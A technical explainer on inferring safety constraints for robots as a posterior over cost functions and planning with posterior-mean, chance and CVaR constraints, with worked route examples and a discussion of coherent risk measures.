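# Conditional value-at-risk of constraint cost under a posterior over cost functions

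## Inferring constraints as a posterior over cost functions

An agent that learns safety rules from watching people or from their feedback ends up with many candidate rules, some more likely than others, and needs a plan that is acceptable given all of them. Two criteria for choosing such a plan are the chance constraint, which limits the probability that the plan breaks the true rule, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the plan's cost over the candidates under which that cost is highest. Both start from a probability distribution over cost functions.

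*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) infers the location of an obstacle on the floor from the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around it, mapped onto a grid of one-foot cells. The reward function was based on distance and came from earlier walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something lay in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three cells and missed some of the obstacle's own. These errors matter little to a robot that copies the volunteers, but a robot that enters by another door, and whose best route runs past one of the doubtful cells, needs to know how likely that cell is to be blocked.

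### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states s (here, the robot's position), actions a (its steps), probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later steps count for less. To these it adds a cost function c(s, a), which gives each action in each state a cost, and a budget d. A policy π, meaning a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost stays within the budget:

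J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that pass.

The occupancy measure makes this much easier to handle. It is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state:

x_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The expected cost at time t is the probability of each state–action pair times that pair's cost, added up over all pairs. Weighting by γ^t, summing over time and swapping the order of the two sums gives

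J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} x_π(s, a) c(s, a)

So expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, and doubling the visits to a cell doubles its contribution. Expected cost is not linear in the policy, because changing an early action also changes which states come later. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states the same result for a version of the measure scaled by 1 − γ.

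The occupancy measure x_π depends on the policy and the transition dynamics, but not on the cost function. A robot can therefore compute x_π once and use it to evaluate its plan under a thousand candidate cost functions, with one weighted sum for each.

### From demonstrations to a likelihood

Constraint inference runs the model backwards, from behavior to cost function. Many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behavior, so most methods assume that the reward is known and solve only for the constraint. Scobee and Sastry did this with a model of a noisy but purposeful demonstrator, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ) and drops to zero if the trajectory breaks the constraint C. For N independent demonstrations D, the likelihood is

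P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)^N) · Π_{ξ in D} e^{R(ξ)} · 1[ξ obeys C]

where Z(C) is the sum of e^{R(ξ)} over all trajectories that obey C. The constraint enters this formula in two places. One demonstration that breaks C makes the whole product zero, so C is out. If every demonstration obeys C, the likelihood rises as Z(C) shrinks, and Z(C) shrinks most when C removes trajectories that a reward-seeker would otherwise have taken. The evidence for a constraint is the attractive route that nobody used.

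Bayes' rule then multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability of each candidate before any demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry took a uniform prior and kept only the single most likely constraint, but the same formula gives a full distribution. Suppose people can cross a room through the middle, with reward −6, or go around by the left or the right, with reward −8 either way. Three people cross, and all go left.

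| Off limits | Chance that one person goes left | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, prior cut tenfold per closed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 11% | 52% |
| Middle and right | 1.00 | 89% | 42% |

All three demonstrations fit every row. They are strong evidence that the middle is closed, but they leave it uncertain whether the right is too. Changing only the prior moves the probability that the right is off limits from 89% to 43%. A fourth person walking around by the right would settle the question.

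With equal priors, the most probable constraint is the most restrictive one the data allow, because the likelihood is generally highest for that constraint. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the constraint can be any set of state–action pairs, the most likely set always bans everything the demonstrators did not do. They avoided this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one barely improved the match between predicted and observed behavior.

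Demonstrations also carry no information about a constraint that never affected the demonstrators' choices. In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a real ban on stepping diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one had almost no reason to take that step. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood to worlds with random transitions and has the same limitation. On a simulated grid, the first five constraints its algorithm picked were correct. The sixth was a false constraint on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm missed real constraints beyond that edge, where a new route is likely to go.

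More recent work also infers constraints from higher-reward routes that the demonstrator did not take. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned dynamics model to generate higher-reward behavior close to the demonstrations, and treat it as synthetic evidence of what the constraint rules out. This removes the need to collect real violations, but does little to identify constraints in regions far from any demonstration.

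### Representing the posterior

A table works for four candidates, but a grid of 81 cells, each either allowed or forbidden, has 2^81 of them. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) therefore samples candidates using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each candidate is a set of forbidden states together with a penalty weight. For each one, the method solves a planning problem to find how a noisy reward-seeker would behave under that candidate, then uses this to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations. At each step, the chain proposes a small change to the current candidate and accepts or rejects it by comparing prior times likelihood before and after. The total probability of the data, which is infeasible to compute, cancels in this comparison. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits candidates in proportion to their posterior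 probability, so a candidate that appears in 3% of the samples has a posterior probability of about 3%.

The method can learn from partial trajectories and imperfect demonstrators. Its weakness is that it must solve a planning problem at every step, and Liu, Xu and colleagues note that it has mostly been validated in discrete state spaces. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid the repeated planning by learning from rankings. A person ranks groups of demonstrations from better to worse, and the method infers constraints of varying severity.

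For large or continuous problems, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) instead fits an approximate posterior by variational inference, which replaces exact sampling with an optimization problem that scales. Each state–action pair gets a feasibility score φ between 0 and 1, the extent to which the action should be allowed there, and its cost is 1 − φ. A neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over each pair's score. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, which is higher when the distributions make the demonstrations likely and stay close to the prior.

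The swap can distort the worst cases. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns rewards rather than constraints, criticizes an earlier variational method for tying the posterior to a single estimated policy, which leaves it with far less variance than the true posterior. Separate Beta distributions cause a related problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an entire ten-cell strip is off limits, at a cost of 1 per cell. Crossing it then costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If a planner draws each cell independently with the same 10% chance, the average cost is still 1, but a total of 10 comes up only about once in ten billion draws. Sampling whole cost functions avoids this. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2026) draw several complete estimates of an unknown constraint from a Gaussian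 process, a probability distribution over functions, and use the disagreement among them to identify what the demonstrations leave unresolved.

### Excess cost

However the samples arise, each supplies a cost hypothesis i: a cost function c_i, a budget d_i and a posterior probability p_i. For a list of n samples, each p_i is 1/n. The excess cost of a policy under hypothesis i is

z_i(π) = J_{c_i}(π) − d_i = Σ_{s,a} x_π(s, a) c_i(s, a) − d_i

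The policy violates the constraint if the excess cost is positive and leaves some of the budget unused if it is negative. For a fixed policy, the only unknown on the right is which hypothesis is true, so the excess cost is a random variable that takes the value z_i(π) with probability p_i. Choosing another policy changes the values but not the probabilities, which depend only on the evidence.

This randomness is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which cost hypothesis is true, and more evidence can reduce it. For example, observing one more pedestrian could remove the doubt about the right-hand side of the room. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in what happens on a run even when the cost function is known. In McPherson and colleagues' simulation, every step had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the seven other directions, and more observations would not lower that chance.

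*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some fraction of people would judge a given lane change safe. If the fraction is 70%, the disagreement among drivers is aleatoric, and more data will not remove it. Uncertainty about whether the fraction is 70% or 90% is epistemic, and more demonstrations reduce it.

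Excess cost averages over aleatoric uncertainty because J_c is an expectation over runs. With a budget of 1, a policy that has zero cost on 99 runs in 100 and a cost of 50 on the other has an expected cost of 0.5, so it satisfies the constraint. A designer who objects to that one run needs a different constraint, because the cost function is known here and a more cautious treatment of the posterior would not help.

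### The posterior-mean constraint

The simplest way to plan with the posterior is to require that the average excess cost be at most 0:

Σ_i p_i z_i(π) ≤ 0

Because expected cost is linear in the cost function, the sum equals the excess cost of π under a single averaged cost function and a single averaged budget. The planner therefore solves one ordinary constrained problem, exactly as if the rule were known, regardless of the number of hypotheses. Subramanian and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian methods, including the variational one, reduced the posterior to its mean constraint in this way.

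The trouble is that unused budget under one hypothesis pays for a violation under another, although only one of them is true. Suppose that the budget is 1 and that the right-hand route costs nothing with probability 95% and 16 with probability 5%. Its excess cost is −1 or 15, and the average is −0.95 + 0.75 = −0.20. The left-hand route costs 0.9 under both hypotheses, an excess of −0.1 for certain. Both routes pass, and by this measure the right-hand one looks safer. (Whether demonstrations can establish that the cost is 16 and not 3 is a separate difficulty.)

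This problem is worse for less probable hypotheses. If the policy has slack s under every other hypothesis, the constraint allows a violation of up to s(1 − p)/p under a hypothesis of probability p, which is 19 times the slack when p is 5% and 99 times when p is 1%.

The posterior-mean constraint is as strict as a worst-case constraint if every budget is 0 and costs are never negative, because the average excess cost can then be 0 only if the excess cost is 0 under every hypothesis with positive probability. These conditions rarely hold in practice. Learned feasibility scores never reach exactly 0 or 1, and Subramanian and colleagues note that the budget is typically a little above 0 for that reason. With a budget of 0.1, a single visit to a cell that is off limits with probability 5% has an average cost of 0.05, so the constraint allows the robot to enter.

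Subramanian and colleagues also object that the mean can be less strict than the true constraint and ignores how much evidence lies behind it. Beta distributions with parameters (19, 1) and (1,900, 100) both have a mean of 0.95, so a planner that uses the mean treats them alike, even though the second represents about a hundred times as much data. Their 10% quantiles are about 0.89 and 0.94. Subramanian and colleagues plan with the quantile instead, so the constraint starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. A quantile of the excess cost is its value-at-risk (VaR), which a chance constraint bounds, and CVaR is the average excess cost beyond that quantile.

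## Chance constraints and CVaR applied to the same posterior

Two plans can have the same quantile of excess cost but very different costs beyond it. A chance constraint ignores this difference, unlike a CVaR constraint. A choice between four routes shows how much this can matter.

### Four routes and three hypotheses

Suppose a robot has inferred three cost hypotheses from demonstrations, H1, H2 and H3, with posterior probabilities 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. The budget is 2 under each. Route A is a shortcut through an area that is off limits only under H3, where entering it has a very high cost. Route B clips the edge of an area that is lightly penalized under both H2 and H3. Route C goes the long way around. Route D is waiting at the door, where the robot is slightly in people's way under every hypothesis. The table gives the excess cost under each hypothesis, and the level β is 0.90.

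| Route | Reward | H1 (0.88) | H2 (0.08) | H3 (0.04) | Mean | Violation probability | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | −1 | +20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −1 | 7.4 |
| B | 9 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.82 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 7 | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.78 | 0.04 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The chance constraint requires the excess cost to be at most 0 with posterior probability at least β:

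Σ_i p_i · 1[z_i(π) ≤ 0] ≥ β

The chance constraint lets the planner exceed the budget under hypotheses with a total probability of at most 1 − β. The planner can take route A, which exceeds the budget only under H3, whether the excess cost is 20 or 2,000. Route B is ruled out because it exceeds the budget under both H2 and H3, which together have probability 0.12.

Value-at-risk (VaR) expresses the same condition in units of cost. Writing Z for the excess cost as a random variable,

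VaR_β(Z) = min{ z : Pr(Z ≤ z) ≥ β }

Sorting the hypotheses from lowest excess cost to highest and adding up their probabilities until the total reaches β gives the VaR, which is the excess cost under the last hypothesis added. For route C, H1 brings the total to 0.88 and H2 brings it to 0.96, so the VaR at 0.90 is the excess cost under H2, −0.5. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is at most 0. If Pr(Z ≤ 0) is at least β, then 0 is in the set above, so the VaR, which is the minimum of that set, is at most 0. Conversely, if the VaR is at most 0, then Pr(Z ≤ 0) is at least Pr(Z ≤ VaR), which is at least β. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that some fields prefer to write the probability and others the quantile.

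Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average excess cost over the worst 1 − β share of the posterior probability, here the worst 10%. For route A, that 10% consists of the 4% on H3, at +20, and another 6% taken from the other hypotheses, at −1:

(0.04 × 20 + 0.06 × (−1)) / 0.10 = 7.4

For route C, the worst 10% of the posterior consists of the 4% on H3, with a value of +0.5, and 6 of the 8 percentage points on H2, with a value of −0.5, so the average is −0.1. For route B, H2 and H3 both have a value of +0.5 and together fill the whole 10%, so the average is +0.5.

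The robot takes the most rewarding route that satisfies the constraint. All four routes pass the posterior-mean constraint, so it takes A. It also takes A under the chance constraint, which rules out only B. If the CVaR must be at most 0, only C and D pass, and the robot takes C. If the designer tolerates a CVaR of up to 1, B passes too, and the robot takes B. Under the worst-case constraint only D passes, so the robot stays at the door.

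Route A has the lower violation probability (0.04 against 0.12), but route B has the lower CVaR (0.5 against 7.4) because A's violations are forty times as large. The right ranking depends on what the cost measures. If every breach is equally bad, as with a door that must never open, only the violation probability matters and A is safer. If the cost measures damage, A is far worse, with an expected overspend of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 against 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 for B.

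Sarykalin and colleagues describe a financial version of route A, in which a trader sells options that pay out only after an extreme market move. The trader almost always keeps the premium but very occasionally takes a huge loss, which VaR does not capture. They remark that a trader may prefer VaR, because traders do not personally pay for large losses, while the company's owner will probably prefer CVaR.

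### Averaging a tail that has atoms

The usual short description of CVaR is "the mean of the values above the quantile". It is correct for continuous distributions, which are the only ones that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, covered when they introduced their method. A sampled posterior is never continuous. Each hypothesis in it carries a lump of probability, called an atom, and the quantile always sits on one. "Above the quantile" can then mean strictly above it, or at it and above, and the two readings disagree:

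| Route | Mean strictly above VaR | Mean at or above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −0.16 | 7.4 |
| B | undefined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.1 |
| D | undefined | −1 | −1 |

At β = 0.90, CVaR averages the worst 10% of the probability, but for route A only 4% lies strictly above the VaR of −1, and 100% lies at or above it. A planner that averaged all costs at or above the VaR would accept route A, whose tail is by far the worst of the four. A planner that averaged only the costs strictly above the VaR would reject route C and have no average for B and D, where no cost exceeds the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR always lies between these two averages where both exist. They also show that neither average is coherent, meaning that each lacks at least one of the properties that make a risk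 measure reliable in optimization.

CVaR avoids the problem by splitting the atom at the quantile and counting only the part that falls in the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues illustrate this with six equally likely scenarios at level 7/12. The tail has probability 5/12, the probability of two and a half scenarios, so CVaR gives weight 2/5 to each of the two worst scenarios and 1/5 to the next one.

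The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula does the splitting automatically:

CVaR_β(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[(Z − τ)+] / (1 − β) }

Here (x)+ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ is a trial threshold. For a sampled posterior, the expectation is the sum Σ_i p_i (z_i − τ)+. As τ increases, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate Pr(Z > τ)/(1 − β). The total therefore falls while Pr(Z > τ) is above 1 − β and rises once it is below, so the minimum is at the β-quantile, the VaR. At that point the expression equals the VaR plus the probability-weighted excess of the worse hypotheses over it, divided by the tail probability 1 − β. The part of the atom at the VaR that belongs to the tail has zero excess, so it counts at the VaR itself, as the split requires.

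For route A, the expression equals 16.4 at τ = −2, 7.4 at τ = −1, 8 at τ = 0 and 20 at τ = 20. The minimum is 7.4, at the VaR of −1, and calculating it doesn't require deciding which side of the quantile an atom belongs to. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use the formula for this reason in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They infer a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations, represent it by samples, and note that defining CVaR as the mean beyond the quantile is valid only for distributions without atoms.

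The formula also gives an upper bound on the CVaR at every τ, so a single τ at which the expression is at most 0 proves that the CVaR is at most 0. For route C, τ = −0.5 is enough. A planner can therefore choose τ along with the policy, and Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this joint search gives the same answer as computing the CVaR of every policy separately. Since excess cost is linear in the occupancy measure, the joint search is a linear program.

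When the posterior is represented by samples, VaR can jump as β changes. For route B it is −1 at β = 0.88 and 0.5 at any slightly higher level, so a change in the third decimal of β can determine whether the route is accepted. CVaR is 0.5 on both sides of that point, and Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that it always changes continuously with β. However, if the worst hypothesis has a probability of 1 − β or more, it fills the entire tail and CVaR equals its excess cost. This always happens at β = 0.95 with 20 or fewer equally weighted samples, so a 95% CVaR constraint on such a sample is the same as the worst-case constraint.

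### A CVaR of at most 0 implies the chance constraint

Route C passes the CVaR test, so it must also pass the chance-constraint test at the same β. CVaR averages values that are all at least as large as the VaR, so any policy whose CVaR is at most 0 also has a VaR of at most 0 and satisfies the chance constraint. The formula gives a longer proof that also shows how much slack the CVaR constraint leaves.

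Suppose CVaR_β(Z) ≤ 0, and let τ be the threshold that attains the minimum, so that

τ + E[(Z − τ)+] / (1 − β) ≤ 0

The second term cannot be negative, so τ is at most 0. If τ is 0, then E[(Z)+] must be 0, and a violation has probability zero. Otherwise write τ = −t with t > 0 and rearrange:

E[(Z + t)+] ≤ t (1 − β)

Whenever Z is above 0, (Z + t)+ is above t. When Z is 0 or below, (Z + t)+ is still at least 0. So (Z + t)+ is never less than t · 1[Z > 0], and taking expectations gives

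t · Pr(Z > 0) ≤ E[(Z + t)+] ≤ t (1 − β)

Dividing by t leaves Pr(Z > 0) ≤ 1 − β, which is the chance constraint.

The proof replaces the chance constraint's step function, which is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, with the ramp (1 + Z/t)+. The ramp starts rising from 0 when the cost is t below the limit, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising. For route C, t is 0.5 and the ramp equals 0 under H1, 0 under H2 and 2 under H3. Its average is 0.08, within the permitted 0.10. This is double the true violation probability of 0.04 because the ramp counts the violation under H3 as 2 instead of 1.

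Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, consider every nonnegative, nondecreasing convex function that equals 1 at the cost limit and exceeds 1 beyond it. Each such function gives a condition that guarantees the chance constraint and that a planner can optimize over. They show that the straight-line ramp, which gives the CVaR constraint, produces the least restrictive of these conditions. So if a designer wants only the chance constraint but cannot solve it directly, CVaR is the mildest substitute in this family.

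Satisfying the chance constraint does not imply satisfying the CVaR constraint. Route A satisfies the chance constraint with probability 0.96, above the required 0.90, but its CVaR is 7.4, above the limit of 0. Any policy whose CVaR is at most 0 also satisfies the posterior-mean constraint, because for any τ the expression in the formula is at least τ + E[Z − τ] = E[Z]. The chance constraint does not guarantee this: if route A's excess cost under H3 were 30, it would still satisfy the chance constraint, but its posterior mean would rise to +0.24.

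Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* include an example in which the CVaR constraint is more conservative than the chance constraint it replaces. The problem is to maximize revenue subject to ten random linear limits that must all hold at once with probability 0.90. The CVaR solution, fitted to 1,000 samples, met all ten limits in 96% of 10,000 fresh samples, above the required 90%, and earned 3.60. Replacing the random limits with their averages earned 7.98, but all ten limits held in only 3% of the fresh samples.

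The probability guarantee from a CVaR constraint covers one limit at a time. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, write the mean, chance and CVaR criteria for one posterior over the parameters of a problem's limits. Their chance constraint requires all the limits to hold together, while their CVaR constraint applies to each limit separately. If a collision limit and a speed limit each have a CVaR of at most 0 at level 0.90, each holds with probability at least 0.90, but both together might hold with probability only 0.80. To restore the joint guarantee, Nemirovski and Shapiro suggest taking the largest excess cost under each hypothesis and applying the CVaR constraint to that.

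### Is CVaR just a stricter chance constraint?

The CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint, so a skeptic can argue that CVaR is only stricter. Anyone worried about route A could instead keep the chance constraint and raise β.

If the uncertain costs and budgets have a joint normal distribution, a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a chance constraint at a higher level. The excess cost of every policy is then normal too, because it is linear in the costs and budgets. Rockafellar and Uryasev give formulas for the normal case in their 1999 paper. At level 0.90, the VaR is the mean plus about 1.28 standard deviations, and the CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75. The VaR at level 0.96 is also about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a 90% CVaR constraint accepts the same policies as a chance constraint at about 96%.

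This also means that comparing the two at the same β is misleading. In a credit-risk example from Sarykalin and colleagues, the CVaR at level 0.95 equals the VaR at level 0.99. Go and colleagues used a level of 0.90 for both criteria in an epidemic-control problem, but 0.80 for the chance constraint and 0.70 for CVaR in a drug-dosing problem. In both problems, the general pattern of which observation times led to good decisions was the same under both criteria, so the choice of criterion does not always matter.

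A posterior over forbidden areas is usually lumpy, however: either the strip is off limits and crossing it costs a lot, or it is not. No level of the chance constraint then reproduces what CVaR does. Raising β to 0.97 does reject route A, whose violation probability is 0.04. But it rejects route C as well, because C's violation probability is also 0.04, and it rejects B. As β rises from 0 to 1, the robot's choice under each criterion changes as follows:

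| Level β | Route under the chance constraint | Route under CVaR ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16 | A | A |
| Above 0.16, up to 0.82 | A | B |
| Above 0.82, up to 0.92 | A | C |
| Above 0.92, up to 0.96 | A | D |
| Above 0.96 | D | D |

Under the chance constraint, the robot either takes the shortcut, A, or stays at the door. It never takes B or C, whatever the constraint level, because A has a higher reward and is no more likely to break the rule. Under the CVaR constraint, the robot chooses each of the four routes in turn as β rises.

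The chance constraint does not limit how large an improbable violation can be. If the +20 in route A is replaced with a general value v, the chance constraint at 0.90 allows any v, while the posterior-mean constraint allows v up to 24. The CVaR is 0.4v − 0.6, so a CVaR constraint at 0.90 allows v up to 1.5. The worst-case constraint allows no v above 0. Raising β changes the hypotheses under which the planner may violate the constraint, but does not limit the size of those violations.

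Raising β, in a chance constraint or in CVaR, also makes the verdict depend more on hypotheses with tiny probabilities that the evidence barely supports. According to the Stanford slides, a level of 0.999 is meaningless for anyone unsure of the distribution's tails. CVaR depends on the sizes of the violations in the tail as well as their probabilities, and the sizes can be manipulated. Multiplying a hypothesis's cost function and budget by ten leaves the rule unchanged but can turn a passing CVaR into a failing one.

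### Constraint, objective or penalty

A planner can use CVaR as a constraint, as the objective, or as a penalty in the objective. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) analyzed these forms for investments in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, with a case study on S&P 100 stocks.

As a constraint, CVaR sits beside a separate reward objective:

maximize reward(π) subject to CVaR_β(Z_π) ≤ ω

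The tolerance ω is in the same units as the cost and has the same effect as raising the budget by ω under every hypothesis. With ω = 0, satisfying the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. With a positive ω, it guarantees only that the policy overspends by no more than ω with probability at least β. Route B, which passes at ω = 1, breaks the rule with probability 0.12. Designers can also impose several constraints at different levels, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call shaping the risk. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0 at level 0.80 and at most 1 at level 0.97 would select route B, whose CVaRs are −0.1 and 0.5. The first requirement keeps the worst fifth of the posterior within budget on average, and the second limits average overspending in the worst 3% to 1.

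When CVaR is the objective, the planner minimizes it subject to a floor on the reward. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this in 1999 to split money among large US stocks, government bonds and small-company stocks, while requiring an expected return of at least 1.1% a month. This problem has a solution whenever some policy can reach the floor, which is convenient when no policy meets a strict safety limit. But nothing caps the risk. The robot takes route B with a reward floor of 8, but if the floor is raised to 10, it takes route A and the planner reports success even though the CVaR is 7.4.

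As a penalty, CVaR enters the objective with a weight λ:

maximize reward(π) − λ · CVaR_β(Z_π)

In the example, the robot takes route A if λ is below about 0.14, B up to about 3.3, C up to about 7.8, and D above that. This weight converts excess cost into units of reward, so it is hard to choose when reward is in minutes saved and cost is in harm to people. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem because their uncertainty is about the reward function itself. They combine the average return across the posterior with the CVaR of the return, where low values are bad. Both terms are in the same units, and their parameter λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. They suggest that a car facing an unfamiliar object on the road should give CVaR a large weight, while a robot vacuum facing an unfamiliar floor pattern need not.

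The three forms are not interchangeable when the planner has only a few policies to choose from. Suppose route C had a reward of 5 instead of 7. The planner would still select it under a CVaR limit of 0, but not under any penalty weight λ, because any weight large enough to make C better than B would also make D better than C. A penalty also favors policies whose CVaR is further below 0, so the planner may give up reward to lower the CVaR of a policy that is already safe, whereas a constraint has no effect once the policy meets it. For a rule that people expect the robot to obey, the constraint form has the advantage of excluding any policy with a CVaR above ω, however high its reward.

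### Which random variable has the tail

CVaR applies to any random variable, and work on safe planning applies it to different ones under the same name. Excess cost is averaged over runs, so it varies only across hypotheses. Most risk-sensitive safe reinforcement learning instead fixes one known cost function and applies CVaR to the total cost, which varies from run to run. One can also pool both kinds of variation by drawing a hypothesis from the posterior, drawing a run, and recording that run's cost under that hypothesis.

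Two routes with a budget of 1 show the difference. On the slippery route, the robot skids on 5% of runs and incurs a cost of 10, whichever hypothesis is true, and otherwise it incurs nothing. The doubtful route costs nothing on any run under hypotheses with a total probability of 95%, and 10 on every run under the others. At β = 0.90, the CVaRs of the excess cost are:

| Random variable | Slippery route | Doubtful route |
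|---|---|---|
| Expected cost across hypotheses | −0.5 | 4 |
| Cost across runs, most probable hypotheses | 4 | −1 |
| Both pooled | 4 | 4 |

A CVaR constraint across hypotheses accepts the slippery route, and one across runs accepts the doubtful route. The pooled version rejects both without distinguishing them, although more demonstrations would help only with the doubtful route. The routes also differ for anyone operating many robots. If a thousand robots took the slippery route, there would almost certainly be about 50 costly runs. If they took the doubtful route, there would most likely be none, but there is a 5% chance that all thousand runs would be costly.

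The pooled constraint is at least as strict as the one across hypotheses, which follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any hypothesis and any τ, the amount by which the average cost exceeds τ is at most the average amount by which the costs of individual runs exceed it, because runs with costs below τ can offset runs with costs above it in the first quantity but not in the second. Averaging over hypotheses and minimizing over τ preserves the inequality. A policy whose pooled CVaR is at most 0 therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint across hypotheses, and hence the chance constraint on the hypotheses.

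Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, are typical of work on cost across runs. The task specifies the cost functions, and the uncertainty lies in how each run unfolds. They constrain the mean of the total cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with the multiple chosen so that the sum would equal the CVaR exactly if the total cost were normal. In simulated tasks with a single constraint, their full algorithm had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method. This is evidence about controlling run-to-run variation, but not about a robot that has the wrong cost function, because every run used the right one.

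In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) consider a robot that has a probability distribution over its own position and is also uncertain about what its sensors will report later. Planners usually average over both, so good outcomes on some branches can hide a bad outcome on another. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that VaR and CVaR of the distance to safe space would instead control how deep into an obstacle the robot might go. The robot is uncertain about its location, not the constraint, so it can reduce the uncertainty by observing its surroundings.

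## Coherence: the properties CVaR has and violation probability lacks

A planner compares policies, adds up costs and mixes plans, and its verdicts should stay consistent when it does. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure coherent if it has all four. In the table below, the risk measure ρ turns the excess cost Z into a single number, and a policy passes if ρ(Z) is at most 0.

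| Property | Condition | Meaning for a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ under every hypothesis, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A policy that never costs more than a passing policy also passes |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | Raising every budget by c lowers the risk by c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hZ) = h·ρ(Z) for h > 0 | Changing the unit of all costs and budgets changes no verdict |
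| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | If two costs each pass, their total passes against the combined budget |

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, restate these properties for robots by imagining an agency that requires a deposit equal to the risk ρ(Z) before a robot may operate. In the constraint setting, ρ(Z) is the smallest amount by which a designer would have to raise every budget for the policy to pass.

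Some popular risk measures lack monotonicity, including the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which Kim and colleagues constrain. Take a policy whose excess cost is 0 under half of the posterior and −1 under the other half. Its mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. With the multiple for β = 0.90, about 1.75, the total is about 0.38, so the constraint rejects the policy even though it never exceeds the budget.

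The violation probability, Pr(Z > 0), is monotone. It is also subadditive, because a sum can be positive only if at least one of its terms is. But it is not in units of cost, so adding 1 to every excess cost need not add 1 to it, and doubling every excess cost leaves it unchanged. VaR, which expresses the chance constraint in units of cost, is monotone, increases by 1 when every excess cost does, and doubles when every excess cost doubles, but it is not subadditive.

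### Two safe crossings can make an unsafe trip

Suppose a robot's trip crosses two strips of floor, each off limits with probability 0.04, independently of the other. Crossing a forbidden strip gives an excess cost of 100, and crossing a permitted one gives 0. At β = 0.95, each crossing has a VaR of 0, because it stays within budget with probability 0.96. The whole trip stays within budget with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, so its VaR is 100.

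The CVaR of one crossing is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the trip, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% chance that both strips are forbidden, at 200, and another 4.84% at 100:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is below 80 + 80 = 160, as subadditivity requires.

A planner that applies a separate chance constraint to each stretch of a journey can therefore approve every stretch of a journey that is very likely to break the rule. With 25 such strips, every crossing passes, but the chance that at least one strip is forbidden is 64%. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, describes the financial equivalent, in which VaR can give a large firm an incentive to split into two smaller ones. (Expected Shortfall is another name for CVaR.)

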